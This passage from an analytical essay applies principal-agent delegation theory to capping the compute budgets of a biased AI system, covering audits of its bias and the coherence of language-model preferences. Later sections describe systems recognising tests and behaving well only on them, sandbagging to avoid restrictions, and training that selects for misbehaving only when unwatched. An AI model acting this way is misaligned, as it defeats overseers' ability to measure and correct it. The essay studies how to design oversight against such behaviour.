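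The principle can fail when jobs come in only a few sizes. Suppose every job merits $100, $500 or $900 with equal probability, and the bias is $250. The best cap is $900, under which the system spends the right amount on the largest jobs but overspends by $250 on the others, for a loss of 0.0417. The developer can instead offer a menu of $133, $567 and $933. For a $100 job the system prefers $350, which is equally far from $133 and $567, so it is willing to take $133. With this menu the system overspends by at most $67, and the loss falls to 0.0022.

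This menu follows the pattern that Anesi and Seidmann found for a finite number of equally spaced, equally likely states. Whenever the system takes less than the largest amount on the menu, it is indifferent between that amount and the next one up. If the bias rises to $260, the best menu becomes $140, $580 and $940. The system has as many options as before and each is larger, so the increase in bias has not reduced its discretion.

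A menu like this is also sensitive to small errors in the estimated bias. If the developer believes the bias is $250 and it is really $251, the system takes $567 for the $100 job. A cap does not produce such a jump. The developer can protect itself by choosing the menu for a bias of $260, which would cost it only about 0.001 more if the bias is actually $250.

Anesi and Seidmann also show that a principal may prefer a less informed agent with the same bias. In the standard model with a bias of $200, suppose the system can find out only whether a job merits more or less than $500, and the developer permits only $250 or $750. For a job in the lower half, the system prefers $450, which is closer to $250. For a job in the upper half, it prefers $950, which is closer to $750. It therefore picks the right amount each time, and the loss is 0.0208, compared with 0.0293 for a fully informed system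 under the best cap. In practice, though, if the developer restricts the system to a crude inspection tool and can read the tool's output itself, the developer has no need to delegate.

### A system that responds too little

With a constant bias, the developer and the system agree about how much more to spend on a larger job. But a system might instead prefer budgets near the middle of the range. Suppose it wants to spend $375 on a job that merits nothing and $625 on a job that merits $1,000. It has no bias on average, but its preferred budget rises by only 25 cents for each extra dollar the job merits.

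Under full discretion, the developer's loss is 0.0469. A cap below $625 would increase the loss by taking money from the largest jobs, and a minimum above $375 would increase it by adding money to the smallest. The developer does better by permitting only two amounts, $250 and $750. The system then chooses $250 when the job merits less than $500 and $750 when it merits more, and the loss falls to 0.0208.

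Adding $500 to the menu as a compromise would undo this. Every amount the system wants lies between $375 and $625, so $500 is always the nearest option. The system would spend $500 on every job, and the developer would have the same loss as under the fixed budget, 0.0833.

*Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) solves this problem for uniformly distributed states, squared losses and preferred actions that change linearly with the state. As Amador and colleagues restate the result, the best set consists of two actions outside the agent's preferred range if the principal's preferred action changes more than twice as fast as the agent's, and is lower than the agent's in the lowest state and higher in the highest. In the example, the developer's preferred amount changes four times as fast as the AI's. If it changed exactly twice as fast, allowing two amounts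 would do as well as full discretion.

Melumad and Shibano also found that when the two parties disagree enough, consulting the informed party benefits the decision maker but harms the informed party. The same happens here. The system's average loss, measured as the squared distance between the amount spent and the amount it prefers, is 0.005 if the developer always spends $500 and 0.036 if the system must choose between $250 and $750, so by its own preferences the system would do better if the developer never consulted it.

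### The general test

Alonso and Matouschek studied general distributions and biases that vary continuously with the state. They found a necessary and sufficient condition for a single interval to be best when losses are squared. Amador and colleagues gave a version of the condition for a cap, which is easy to apply to budgets.

Label each job by x, the amount the system wants to spend on it. Let p(x) be the amount the developer wants, F(x) the share of jobs on which the system wants x or less, and f(x) the corresponding density. If the system doesn't want less than the developer on the smallest job, a cap c is the best possible limit when:

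- F(x) + [x − p(x)]f(x) never falls as x rises towards the cap;
- for every x above the cap, the jobs on which the system wants at least x merit no more than x on average, and at x = c they merit exactly c.

The second condition sets the cap equal to the average budget merited by the jobs it binds on, as before. The first condition rules out gaps. The difference x − p(x) is the overspend, and multiplying it by f(x) weights it by how common such jobs are. F(x) always rises, so the sum can fall only if the weighted overspend falls faster than F(x) rises. This can happen because larger jobs are rarer or because the system overspends much less on them. In the standard model the sum is x, which rises steadily. For the system that keeps to middling budgets, the sum falls by 8 for each unit of x, so a gap helps.

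Sometimes the best set of permitted amounts has a gap in the middle and leaves the agent some freedom at either end. In an example from Amador and colleagues, rescaled here to dollars, the amounts the agent wants are spread evenly from $0 to $1,000. The principal mostly wants either $0 or $1,000, and switches quickly from one to the other in the middle of the range. If the switch happens between $375 and $625, the best set permits amounts up to $73 and amounts from $927 to $1,000. A developer might face this if most jobs are either worthless or worth running at full scale.

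According to Alonso and Matouschek, an interval is best when the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the principal's. This supports a plain cap for a system with a small bias and jobs of every size. The support is weaker when the developer's records show only a few standard job sizes, or when the system's spending barely changes from job to job. Amador and Bagwell (2013) extended the conditions for an interval to losses that are not squared.

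### Making the system investigate

All of these limits assume that the system already knows what each job merits. If finding out takes effort, the limit also affects whether the system investigates or guesses.

*The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) considers an agent that agrees with the principal about every action but must make the effort to find out the state. Full discretion would be ideal if the agent were informed, but it also makes it easier for the agent to guess instead of finding out. In a budget version of the paper's opening example, jobs merit $100, $500 or $900 with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. The AI system may spend any of those three amounts, and its preferences match the developer's.

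A system that doesn't inspect the job spends $500 and has an expected loss of 0.12. Inspection would reduce this loss to zero, a gain of 0.12. If the developer forbids spending $500, a system that doesn't inspect must guess $100 or $900. Its expected loss is then 0.28, because it is often wrong by $800. A system that inspects loses only 0.04, since it needs the forbidden amount only on the $500 jobs. The ban therefore doubles the gain from inspection to 0.24. If the effort of inspecting is equivalent to a loss between 0.12 and 0.24, the system inspects only when $500 is forbidden, and the ban reduces the developer's loss from 0.12 to 0.04.

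In Szalay's general model, the agent's effort raises the chance that it learns the state, and otherwise it learns nothing. The best set of permitted actions includes every action except, possibly, those in a symmetric gap around the action that would be best without information. A wider gap always makes the agent work harder, but it also makes some decisions worse. The gap is therefore worth having only if the agent cares enough about the outcome to respond to the gap, but not so much that it would investigate thoroughly anyway. In one numerical case, with all states equally likely, the gap removes about 4.5% of the range of actions. When almost all the states lie at the two extremes, it removes about 17%.

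Ball and Gao add a bias, which makes a gap more useful to the developer. With a bias of $200, a system that has learned nothing about a job prefers to spend $700, because jobs merit $500 on average. Suppose the developer's only limit is to forbid amounts between $600 and $800. That system is then indifferent between $600 and $800. If it chooses $600, as Ball and Gao assume, the developer's loss on uninspected jobs falls from 0.123 to 0.093. On inspected jobs, the gap raises the loss by only 0.0007, by the formula given earlier. The gap also makes guessing less attractive to the system, so inspection becomes about 11% more valuable to it. The developer could break the tie in favor of $600 by raising the upper end of the gap to $810.

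In the standard model with costly investigation, some such gap is provably optimal for any bias up to $250, whatever the cost of effort. The best cap is also higher than 1 − b, because a system that may spend more on large jobs has more reason to find out which jobs are large. For larger biases, a plain cap can be best again, because the damage from permitting high amounts may outweigh the value of the extra effort.

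Ball and Gao find that a principal may prefer a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. If the two agree, forbidding guesses around the agent's favourite also rules out the principal's favourite. If the agent wants slightly more than the principal does, the principal can forbid the agent's favourite guess and keep its own. The effect is small. In their leading example, the ideal bias never exceeds about $45, and a $36 bias helps about as much as removing a $27 bias from a fully informed agent. This is a weak reason for a developer to preserve a bias, especially if it cannot measure the bias to within a few dollars.

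A gap in the allowed budgets helps only if the AI system inspects jobs more thoroughly when the information is worth more to it. If training has already fixed how thoroughly it inspects, forbidding $500 in the three-size example only makes its guesses worse, and the developer's loss rises from 0.12 to 0.28. A simple test is to remove the middle budget for a random sample of jobs and count how many more the system inspects. Removing it during training may work better, since rewards can still change the system's behavior then. If the developer pays for the compute, an inspection should also cost less than the improvement it brings to the developer's result, which is 0.08 in the example.

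Both models also assume that the principal can observe neither the effort nor whether it succeeded. A developer can often observe part of this, because logs record which files the system opened and which tests it ran. The developer can then require a test run before approving any budget above, say, $300, which is more direct than forbidding a range of amounts. But the developer cannot tell from the logs whether the system used what it found. The system could run the test, ignore the result and request its usual $500. If that is likely, the developer has a reason to forbid the usual amount as well.

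## Measuring the bias of a learned system

The best cap depends on b, which we have so far assumed the developer knows. But nobody sets b explicitly in a system that learns its behaviour through training, so the developer has to estimate it from what the system does. The estimate is meaningful only if the system's choices are consistent enough for one number to describe them.

### Two readings of an AI system's preferences

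Bergemann and colleagues interpret "AI preferences" in two ways. Read literally, preferences are rewards, and the system is optimising for something its training instilled. This is hard to identify because a language model first learns to predict text, and later training changes its rewards in complicated ways. The phrase can also be shorthand for coherent choices. If a system spends $200 more than each job merits, the developer can treat it as if it were maximising −(a − θ − 0.2)², whatever happens inside it. Economists call this approach revealed preference.

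If a system literally has preferences, it makes sense to look for them inside it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained simple linear formulas that use a language model's internal activity to predict how highly the model ranks an outcome. In larger models, these formulas accounted for the model's choices almost as well as a ranking fitted to those choices. The models therefore contain information about how they rank outcomes, though this alone doesn't prove that they use it to choose. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both internal representations and dispositions to act when they ask whether language models have beliefs and desires.

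Treating the bias b as a summary of the system's past choices is enough to set a cap, because the formulas use only how spending varies with the job and the limit. But the summary covers only choices of the same kind. A developer that measures b on data-processing jobs learns little about what the system would spend on training runs, unless the overspending comes from a stable goal that affects both.

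### What the choices must look like

Mazeika and colleagues use two standard conditions on preferences. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the system prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, for example, a system that prefers $600 to $500 and $500 to $400 for the same job also prefers $600 to $400. When both conditions hold over a finite list of options, a utility function can give each option a number so that the system always prefers the option with the higher number.

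The delegation models need more than a ranking. A system with a $200 bias should want $600 for a $400 job and $700 for a $500 job. If the cap is $550, it should take $550 for either job, because that is the permitted amount nearest to the one it wants.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) states further conditions in terms of choice probabilities. The model's answer must be one of the options offered, and changing an option's label must not change how often the model picks it. The odds of the model picking one option over another must also stay the same when a third option is added.

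This last condition matters for caps because a system might treat the limit as a hint about what to spend and always use 80% of it. It would spend $800 when the limit is $1,000 and $400 when the limit is $500. Such a system has no fixed b, and lowering its cap reduces spending on every job instead of only the large ones. To check for this, the developer can run the same small jobs under two caps. With a fixed $200 bias, a $200 job should get $400 whether the cap is $800 or $1,000.

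### How coherent the choices of language models are

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each question presented two outcomes and asked the model which it preferred, and the model could answer only "A" or "B". They generally repeated each question ten times and also asked it with the two outcomes swapped. They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a scatter σ(x) around it, so that

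P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and the square root is also 1, the model should pick the better one 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models grew. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. The rankings also held up in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini when the researchers changed the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels, or put the question after long software logs. On open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

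Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, so they ask whether the choices extend sensibly to new cases. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of one outcome, ordered from least to most desirable. They compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose the outcome at least as often after each improvement. If it chooses the fourth version over some alternative 50% of the time and the fifth only 48%, it fails for that alternative.

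Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these comparisons passed. The best configuration, Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1%. But when the models saw two versions from the same ladder side by side, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. Larger models in the GPT-5.4 family were not reliably more coherent. Turning on reasoning raised the pass rate at all three sizes in that family, from 41.3% to 58.6% at the standard size, but lowered it in GLM-4.5.

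The pass rate counts a whole curve as a failure if it has one small dip, yet the closest curve without reversals still fitted the choices very well, with an average R² of 0.93. A model that ignores the improvements altogether also passes the test, and the curves for Opus 4.6 were notably flat. For a developer, the general direction of the choices matters more than perfect order. A system that spends slightly less on a $510 job than on a $500 job adds a little noise to the estimate of b, but one whose spending hardly varies with the job needs a different delegation set.

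Coherence also varied by subject. With reasoning on, the pass rate averaged 89% for outcomes about life and species and 39% for those about personal freedom. Budgets may be among the easier cases, because amounts of money are easier to order than degrees of freedom. But *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that a single ranking is often not the best summary of a model's preferences. If a system switches between a thrifty ranking and a generous one, its average bias won't accurately describe either ranking.

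### From stated choices to actual spending

A model that says it prefers an outcome may do nothing to bring it about. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) compared five frontier models' stated preferences among various entities with their later behaviour. All five gave donation advice that matched their preferences and refused more often to recommend donations to entities they liked less, but the results for task performance were mixed. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that models changed the quality of their work in response to calls for more effort or signs of harm, but not when they had a chance to achieve outcomes they had said they preferred. Asking a system how much it would like to spend is therefore a poor substitute for observing its spending decisions.

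In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then start work on them. In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one exactly twice as long as the other. When tedious and creative tasks were the same length, models chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues doubt that developers deliberately trained models to have this preference, since many customers want AI systems to do their tedious work.

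If compute budgets follow the same pattern, a system might use too little compute on data cleaning and too much on open-ended research, and an average over both would hide two different biases. The developer should therefore estimate b separately for each kind of job. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested a similar assumption in surveys of models' cultural values, that results on a few issues predict results on others, and reported significant limitations in such surveys.

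### Wording, order and instructions

Some models pick the first or second option regardless of its content. When they had no strong preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question forces a choice. Averaging over both orders of the options turns such answers into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices better.

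Wang and colleagues count the resulting cycles as incoherence, whatever their cause. On questions from the website Quora, more capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Without the six models that had the strongest position biases, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer significant. For tasks drawn from 44 occupations, the correlation without such models was −0.25, also not significant. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) likewise found order effects in every model whose willingness to pay it could estimate.

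A developer can measure the order effect and remove it from the estimate of bias by averaging over both orders. Suppose the system picks from a menu of budgets and overspends by $260 on average when the menu runs from smallest to largest, but by $140 when it runs the other way. The bias is the average of the two, $200, and the order adds or subtracts $60. If the menu used in deployment always starts with the smallest amount, the system will still overspend by $260 on average.

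A bias toward one answer word can mislead in the same way. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked models whether using a tool was a wise choice and then reversed the wording, for example by asking whether it was a mistake. Some models mostly answered "no" both times, so they seemed reluctant to use the tool under the first wording and eager under the second. A developer that asks only "Does this job need more compute?" could mistake such a system for one that prefers to use little compute. *Mind the Gap* (2026) used five wordings for each comparison and also let models answer that they had no preference or that it depended, so that a forced answer would not be mistaken for a real preference.

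Instructions are a different matter, because a system is supposed to respond to them. Bergemann and colleagues, citing Goldstein and Lederman (2025), stress that in most settings an AI system's preferences depend on what someone has told it to do. A system told to make a million dollars will favour different actions from the same system told to tidy a database. Bergemann and colleagues also cite that work to point out that a system may acquire preferences from its context in ways that people find hard to predict. On this view, b describes a system together with its instructions, so a developer that rewrites the instructions has to measure b again.

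Context shifts some models' choices much more than others'. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) gave four models 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a more commercial one, such as whether to halt food production when contamination is legal but rising. Park then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, and collected 50 answers to each version of each dilemma. Where a model had at first favoured caution, the added context reversed its majority answer in 67% of cases for raw Llama 3.1 8B, 8.8% for the same model trained to follow instructions, 25% for GPT-5 mini and 1.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

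A reversal here is not necessarily incoherent, since a firm close to bankruptcy may have good reason to choose differently. The experiment also tested values that vendors deliberately train into models, so a model whose answers on food safety stay the same may still change its answers about money. GPT-5 mini never reversed its answer on physical safety but did so in 78% of cases about the welfare of third parties. Before setting a cap, a developer could tell the system to spend as little as the job allows and see how much of the bias remains.

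### Running the audit

The developer first draws a random sample of jobs of every size and determines the right budget for each, for example by running the job at several budgets and finding the point where spending more is no longer worthwhile. The engineers who do this should not see the system's budgets, which could influence theirs. The system then sets a budget for each job several times, without a cap and with the same instructions it will have in use. The average gap between its budgets and the right ones estimates b.

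Here is a small audit with three runs per job:

| The job merits | Budgets the system chose | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $220, $300, $380 | $200 |
| $300 | $430, $470, $540 | $180 |
| $500 | $640, $730, $790 | $220 |
| $700 | $820, $910, $970 | $200 |

The average gap is $200. Budgets for the same job vary around their own average with a standard deviation of about $72, which is the noise. When both figures are squared, bias accounts for 88% of the squared error. The gap differs a little between jobs, but noise alone could explain this, since each job's average comes from only three runs and has a standard error of about $42. The average over all twelve choices has a standard error of about $21, so the true bias could easily be $160 or $240, and the cap will have to allow for that. If the developer wants a better estimate, testing new jobs will usually help more than rerunning the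 same four, because it is the only way to find out whether the bias is different on other jobs.

A system can disagree with its developer even when the average gap between them is zero. The system that prefers middling budgets, from $375 for a worthless job to $625 for a $1,000 one, overspends on small jobs and underspends on large ones, and the gaps cancel. The developer should therefore also fit a line to spending against merit. A constant bias gives a slope of 1, while this system gives a slope of 0.25.

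If the engineers set every merit $50 too low, the estimate of b will be $50 too high. Random errors in the merits they set leave the average gap correct but lower the slope. If jobs of every size are equally common and the random errors are about $100, a true slope of 1 would be measured as 0.89.

The developer can also look for the cause of the gap by telling the system how much some jobs merit. If the system still spends $600 on a job after learning that it merits $400, misjudgment does not fully explain the overspending. If the overspending stops, the evidence is less clear, because the system may have taken the figure as an instruction.

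### The trap of measuring under a cap

Developers will often want to estimate b from ordinary records, which were usually made with a cap in force. Suppose the bias is $200 and the cap is set at the best level, $800. The system overspends by $200 on jobs that merit less than $600, which make up 60% of the total. It spends $800 on each of the rest, which is too much for jobs that merit less than $800 and too little for jobs that merit more, and these errors average zero. The average overspend across all jobs is therefore 0.6 × $200, or $120.

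If the developer reads $120 as the bias, the formula 1 − b gives a looser cap of $880. The old cap hid the bias on large jobs, and the developer has mistaken the cap's success for evidence that the system needs less restraint. Under the new cap, the average overspend rises to $149, for which the formula gives a cap of $851. If the developer keeps repeating the review, the cap settles near $858 and never returns to $800.

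For any cap c between b and 1, the average overspend is

(c − b)b + [b² − (1 − c)²]/2.

At the best cap, where c = 1 − b, this reduces to b(1 − 2b). A bias of $300 under its best cap of $700 also gives $120, so the average is not enough to tell the two systems apart.

With a bias of $200, the mistake raises the loss only slightly, from 0.0293 to 0.0304. The effect is much worse with a bias of $400. The best cap is then $600 and the average overspend under that cap is only $80, so the developer would raise the cap to $920. The loss would rise from 0.0747 to 0.1047, more than the 0.0833 from giving every job $500.

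Measuring the bias only on cases where the cap did not bind corrects the error. In the example, these are the jobs that merit less than $600, and the gap on each is exactly $200. The other jobs can be used to check the cap, which should equal the average amount they merit. When the cap is $880, the jobs it binds on merit $840 on average, which suggests that the cap is too high.

Noise makes the correction slightly harder. Suppose the system overspends by either $100 or $300, with equal chance. If the developer discards every case where spending reached the $800 cap, it loses the larger overspends on jobs that merit between $500 and $700 but keeps the smaller ones, so its estimate of the average overspend falls from $200 to $183. The developer should instead select cases by what the job merits. On jobs that merit less than $500, neither overspend reaches the cap, so the average is $200 again.

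This works only if the bias is the same on small jobs as on large ones, which the developer cannot confirm from records kept under a cap. The developer can test it by lifting the cap for a random sample of live jobs. In the standard model, lifting it on one job in fifty adds only about 0.0002 to the average loss. The developer could also record the amounts the system requests before the account cuts them to $800. This would not add to the loss, but a system that expects the cut has no reason to request exactly the amount it prefers.

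### Tests that do not resemble use

An audit that uses invented jobs and spends no real money may measure behaviour that never occurs in practice. The system may also recognise that it is being tested, as Wang and colleagues cite several 2025 studies finding that recent models often do. They think this threatens their own results less than most, because their models had to work on the tasks they chose and the "right" choice was far from obvious. A budget audit is more vulnerable, since a system can easily guess that the developer wants it to be thrifty.

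If a system with a $200 bias recognises half of the test jobs as tests and spends exactly what those jobs merit, the audit measures a bias of only $100. The developer then sets the cap at $900 instead of $800. If the system recognises all of the test jobs, the audit measures no bias and the developer sets no useful cap.

Bergemann and colleagues assume that an AI system can conceal a capability but cannot fake one it lacks, and they note that models have occasionally underperformed strategically on evaluations. By that reasoning, accurate budgets in a test are good evidence that the system can judge how much spending a job merits, but much weaker evidence that it will spend that amount when nobody is checking. Large errors are ambiguous, because a capable system could make them deliberately.

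The most useful precaution is to choose the audit cases after the work is done. The developer draws jobs at random from last month's live work and only then establishes what budget each merited. Nothing distinguished these jobs from the others when the system set their budgets. The developer can also compare bills for similar jobs in tests and in live use, which doesn't require knowing what any of them merited. If small jobs cost $80 more in live use, the test has understated the bias by about $80.

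## Setting the limit when the bias is uncertain

Even a careful audit leaves the developer unsure of the bias. Suppose the developer thinks training is equally likely to have taught the system to spend exactly what each job merits or to overspend by $400. Then b is either 0 or 0.4, and the average bias is $200, the same as in earlier examples.

Under full discretion the developer loses b² on every job, so its expected loss is the average of the squared biases, written E[b²]. That is half of 0.16, or 0.080, which is twice the loss from a system with a known bias of $200. If b̄ is the mean bias and σ² its variance, then

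E[b²] = b̄² + σ².

Each term is 0.04 here, so uncertainty about the bias accounts for half the loss.

A fixed budget of $500 has a loss of 0.083, so full discretion is only slightly better. Herrmann and colleagues find that when the agent's values may differ from the principal's, handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment and total trust in the agent's beliefs. As Bergemann and colleagues point out, their analysis compares using no AI with giving it full discretion. The developer can also set a cap.

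### One cap for every possible bias

For a known bias, the slope of the developer's loss as the cap c rises is b² − (1 − c)². A developer that doesn't know b can average this slope over the possible biases, which gives E[b²] − (1 − c)². The slope is zero at

c = 1 − √E[b²].

The formula holds as long as every possible b is between 0 and 1/2. If the system might spend too little, the developer would need a minimum budget as well. In the example, the square root of 0.08 is 0.283, so the best cap is $717.

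| What the developer does | Expected loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every job $500 | 0.083 | $289 |
| Gives full discretion | 0.080 | $283 |
| Sets one cap of $717 | 0.044 | $209 |
| Learns the bias first, then sets the cap | 0.037 | $193 |

With a known bias of $200, the best cap is $800 and the loss is 0.029. If the bias is instead equally likely to be zero or $400, the best cap falls to $717, because losses are squared and the possible $400 bias therefore counts for more. This cap is a compromise between the two cases. If the system is unbiased, the cap only reduces spending on large jobs, and the developer takes an avoidable loss of 0.008. If the bias is $400, a $600 cap would have been best.

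A developer that ignored its uncertainty and set the cap at $800, based on the average bias, would lose 0.045 instead of 0.044, so even this much uncertainty hardly changes the result. Ordinary measurement error matters far less. The audit in the previous section estimated a bias of $200 with a standard error of about $21, and allowing for that error lowers the best cap from $800 to $799.

Uncertainty about the bias matters more if the audit could be badly wrong, for example because the system recognised the test jobs and behaved well on them. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the true bias is $500 and otherwise trusts the estimate of $200. The best cap is then $753. A developer that can't assign probabilities could instead base its rule on the largest bias it considers possible, as *Delegation without Priors* (2026) does.

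A cap limits the harm on each job, but a developer can also limit how many jobs the system affects. This matters more when the AI might want to do harm. *Friend or Foe* considers this case, with a designer who has an AI recommend which patients to treat and controls what information it gets about them. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI can only distinguish one group of 1% from everyone else, it can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%. The same restriction also limits how much good a well-meaning AI can do.

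### Letting the system choose its own limit

In the example, the developer would like to set no cap on an unbiased system and a $600 cap on a biased one. Letting the system choose between the two would not show which kind it is, because a biased system would never choose the $600 cap when having no cap permits everything the cap does. The choice can reveal the bias only if having no cap comes with some drawback that matters more to a biased system than to an unbiased one.

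Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, works out when such a drawback is worth adding. In the model, the agent knows its bias and first picks one delegation set from a menu. It then learns the state and takes an action from that set. The principal can vary each set's lowest and highest actions and any gaps between them.

Raising the lowest allowed action helps to separate the two types. A system with a $400 bias never wants to spend less than $400, so a $400 minimum doesn't constrain it, while an unbiased system would strongly prefer to spend less on small jobs. The highest allowed action is harder to set because the developer wants it to be lower for the more biased system, but that system cares most about having it high. The developer must therefore leave a gap in the actions allowed by the option meant for the less biased system, so that the more biased one doesn't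 choose it.

Whether this pays depends on how much large errors cost. Suppose first that the loss is proportional to the error, so that $200 too much is only twice as bad as $100 too much. Let the bias be either $100 or $400, with equal chance. The best single cap is then $750. The developer can instead offer two options:

- any budget up to $750, except those between $500 and $700
- any budget from $400 to $735.

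The system with the $400 bias slightly prefers the second option. The system with the $100 bias prefers the first because it includes small budgets. The gap makes that system spend up to $100 less than it wants on some jobs and up to $100 more on others. Without the gap, it would overspend by $100 on all of them, so its average error stays the same, while the cap on the more biased system falls by $15. This lowers the average error across all jobs by only about $1, from $176 to $175.

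With squared losses, the gap now increases the developer's loss, because the larger errors add more loss than the smaller ones remove. In the earlier example, the bias is either $0 or $400 and the single cap is $717. Putting a $200 gap in the unbiased system's option raises the developer's loss on that system by 0.00067. The biased system will then accept a cap that is only about $1.40 lower, which reduces the developer's loss on that system by 0.00011. The gap therefore adds about six times as much loss as it removes.

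Tanner proves that a single cap for all possible biases is best whenever the loss grows with the square of the error or a higher power. This holds for any number of possible biases and any probabilities, provided that jobs of every size are equally common. For lower powers, a menu with gaps is better if every possible bias is below $500. A gap makes the errors more spread out, which harms the principal more when large errors count more heavily. Filling a gap benefits the principal exactly as much as the agent when losses are squared, and more than the agent when the power is higher.

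The result also depends on the absence of payments. In a broad class of cases with payments, Tanner finds that the principal does better by charging the more biased agent for a wider choice of actions. For an AI system, such a charge would have the problems already described for a flat charge per dollar.

Bergemann and colleagues reach the same conclusion for squared losses with a different argument. They start with any menu and, for each possible bias, find the plain cap that a system with that bias would like exactly as much as the option it chooses from the menu. The developer does at least as well under that cap as under the option. These matched caps never fall as the bias rises, because otherwise a more biased system would have chosen a less biased system's option. The developer's ideal cap, by contrast, falls as the bias rises. Some single cap therefore lies between the matched cap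 and the ideal cap for every possible bias, and moving each system to that cap cannot hurt the developer.

If the harm from an error is proportional to the square of its size, a developer gains nothing by asking the system to pick its own limit. To set different limits for different systems, the developer needs evidence that would be hard for a biased system to produce.

### Permissions that depend on a test

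A capability test can provide such evidence, because an incapable system can't pass it. Developers already use tests this way. Bergemann and colleagues quote policies from Anthropic (2024), Google DeepMind (2025) and OpenAI (2025) that make deployment depend on how capable a model proves to be. Track records from a trial deployment can serve the same purpose.

However, a capable system can fail a test on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues treat this as an incentive problem. In their model, a system's capability is the highest action it can carry out, which could be the largest compute budget it can use. The developer knows what bias goes with each capability and announces a cap for each score. The system can then earn any score up to its true capability.

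The announced caps work as intended only if a higher score never brings a lower cap. Suppose a strong system has a capability of $1,000 and a bias of $400, while a weak one has a capability of $800 and a bias of $100. The developer has one of them but doesn't know which, and each is equally likely. It would like to cap the strong system at $600 and let the weak one spend up to its $800 maximum. But if it announces those caps, the strong system will fail the test on purpose to get the $800 cap. The developer's best option is to cap both at $708.

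If the strong system instead has the $100 bias and the weak one has the $400 bias, the developer would like to cap the strong system at $900 and the weak one at $600. The strong system has an incentive to pass the test, and the weak one can't pass it. The developer therefore gets the same result as if it knew which system it had.

| | Bias rises with capability | Bias falls with capability |
|---|---|---|
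| Caps the developer would like (strong, weak) | $600, $800 | $900, $600 |
| Loss if the developer knows which system it has | 0.0423 | 0.0417 |
| Loss if it relies on the test to assign those caps | 0.0490 | 0.0417 |
| Loss with a $708 cap for both | 0.0468 | 0.0468 |

When bias rises with capability, relying on the test is worse than not testing. Bergemann and colleagues prove more generally that testing achieves the full-information result if bias falls as capability rises, but that the best use of the test is no better than a common cap if bias rises with capability.

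Mixed cases fall in between. Suppose three equally likely systems have capabilities of $800, $900 and $1,000, and biases of $100, $400 and $100. The middle system would fail tests on purpose to get the weakest system's cap, so those two must share a cap of $708. The strongest system can prove its capability by passing the hardest test, so it gets a separate cap of $900.

It is unclear whether bias rises or falls with capability in practice. More capable models might share human values more closely, but Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had a stronger tendency to avoid tedious work, though that is only one kind of preference. A developer could check by running the same budget audit on several of its own models.

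There is better evidence that models can underperform deliberately. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models did worse on purpose after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of a capability. They also cite work in which models did badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on general ones. A system may not need to plan this. If a developer retrains the versions it catches misbehaving and keeps the others, it may end up selecting for versions that misbehave only when nobody is watching.

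The problem is probably easier in one respect than the model suggests. A developer knows how large its system is and how much computing power went into training it, and the system can't hide either fact. Researchers have also tried to expose hidden abilities by adding small amounts of noise to an AI model. If such methods reliably identify the strong system, the developer can give it the tighter cap whatever it scores on the test.

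In other respects the model makes the developer's problem easier than it really is. It makes the usual assumption that the system judges every job perfectly. It also assumes that the developer knows how bias varies with capability, which would itself take a lot of measurement. The model has only one round of testing, so the developer can't revise the cap after watching the system work. Bergemann and colleagues mark the paper as preliminary. They consider only caps in the testing example, but report that caps came close to the best possible limits in simulations.

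### Lowering the bias or knowing it better

The developer may also be able to choose between training methods. One might produce a low bias on average but with unpredictable results, while another might reliably produce a somewhat higher bias. Bergemann and colleagues call the mean of the developer's beliefs about the bias "mean alignment" and the variance "interpretability", so a smaller variance means a more interpretable system.

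Under full discretion, the loss is the sum of the bias's squared mean and its variance. The best cap also depends only on this sum, so the same $717 cap is best for a system with a bias of either $0 or $400 and for one with a known bias of $283. Under that cap, however, the loss is 0.044 for the system with the uncertain bias and 0.050 for the one with the known bias.

To see why, compare a known bias with one that is equally likely to be $100 higher or $100 lower:

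| Mean bias | Best cap, bias known | Best cap, bias uncertain | Loss, bias known | Loss, bias uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $900 | $859 | 0.0087 | 0.0154 |
| $200 | $800 | $776 | 0.0293 | 0.0332 |
| $300 | $700 | $684 | 0.0540 | 0.0549 |
| $350 | $650 | $636 | 0.0653 | 0.0648 |

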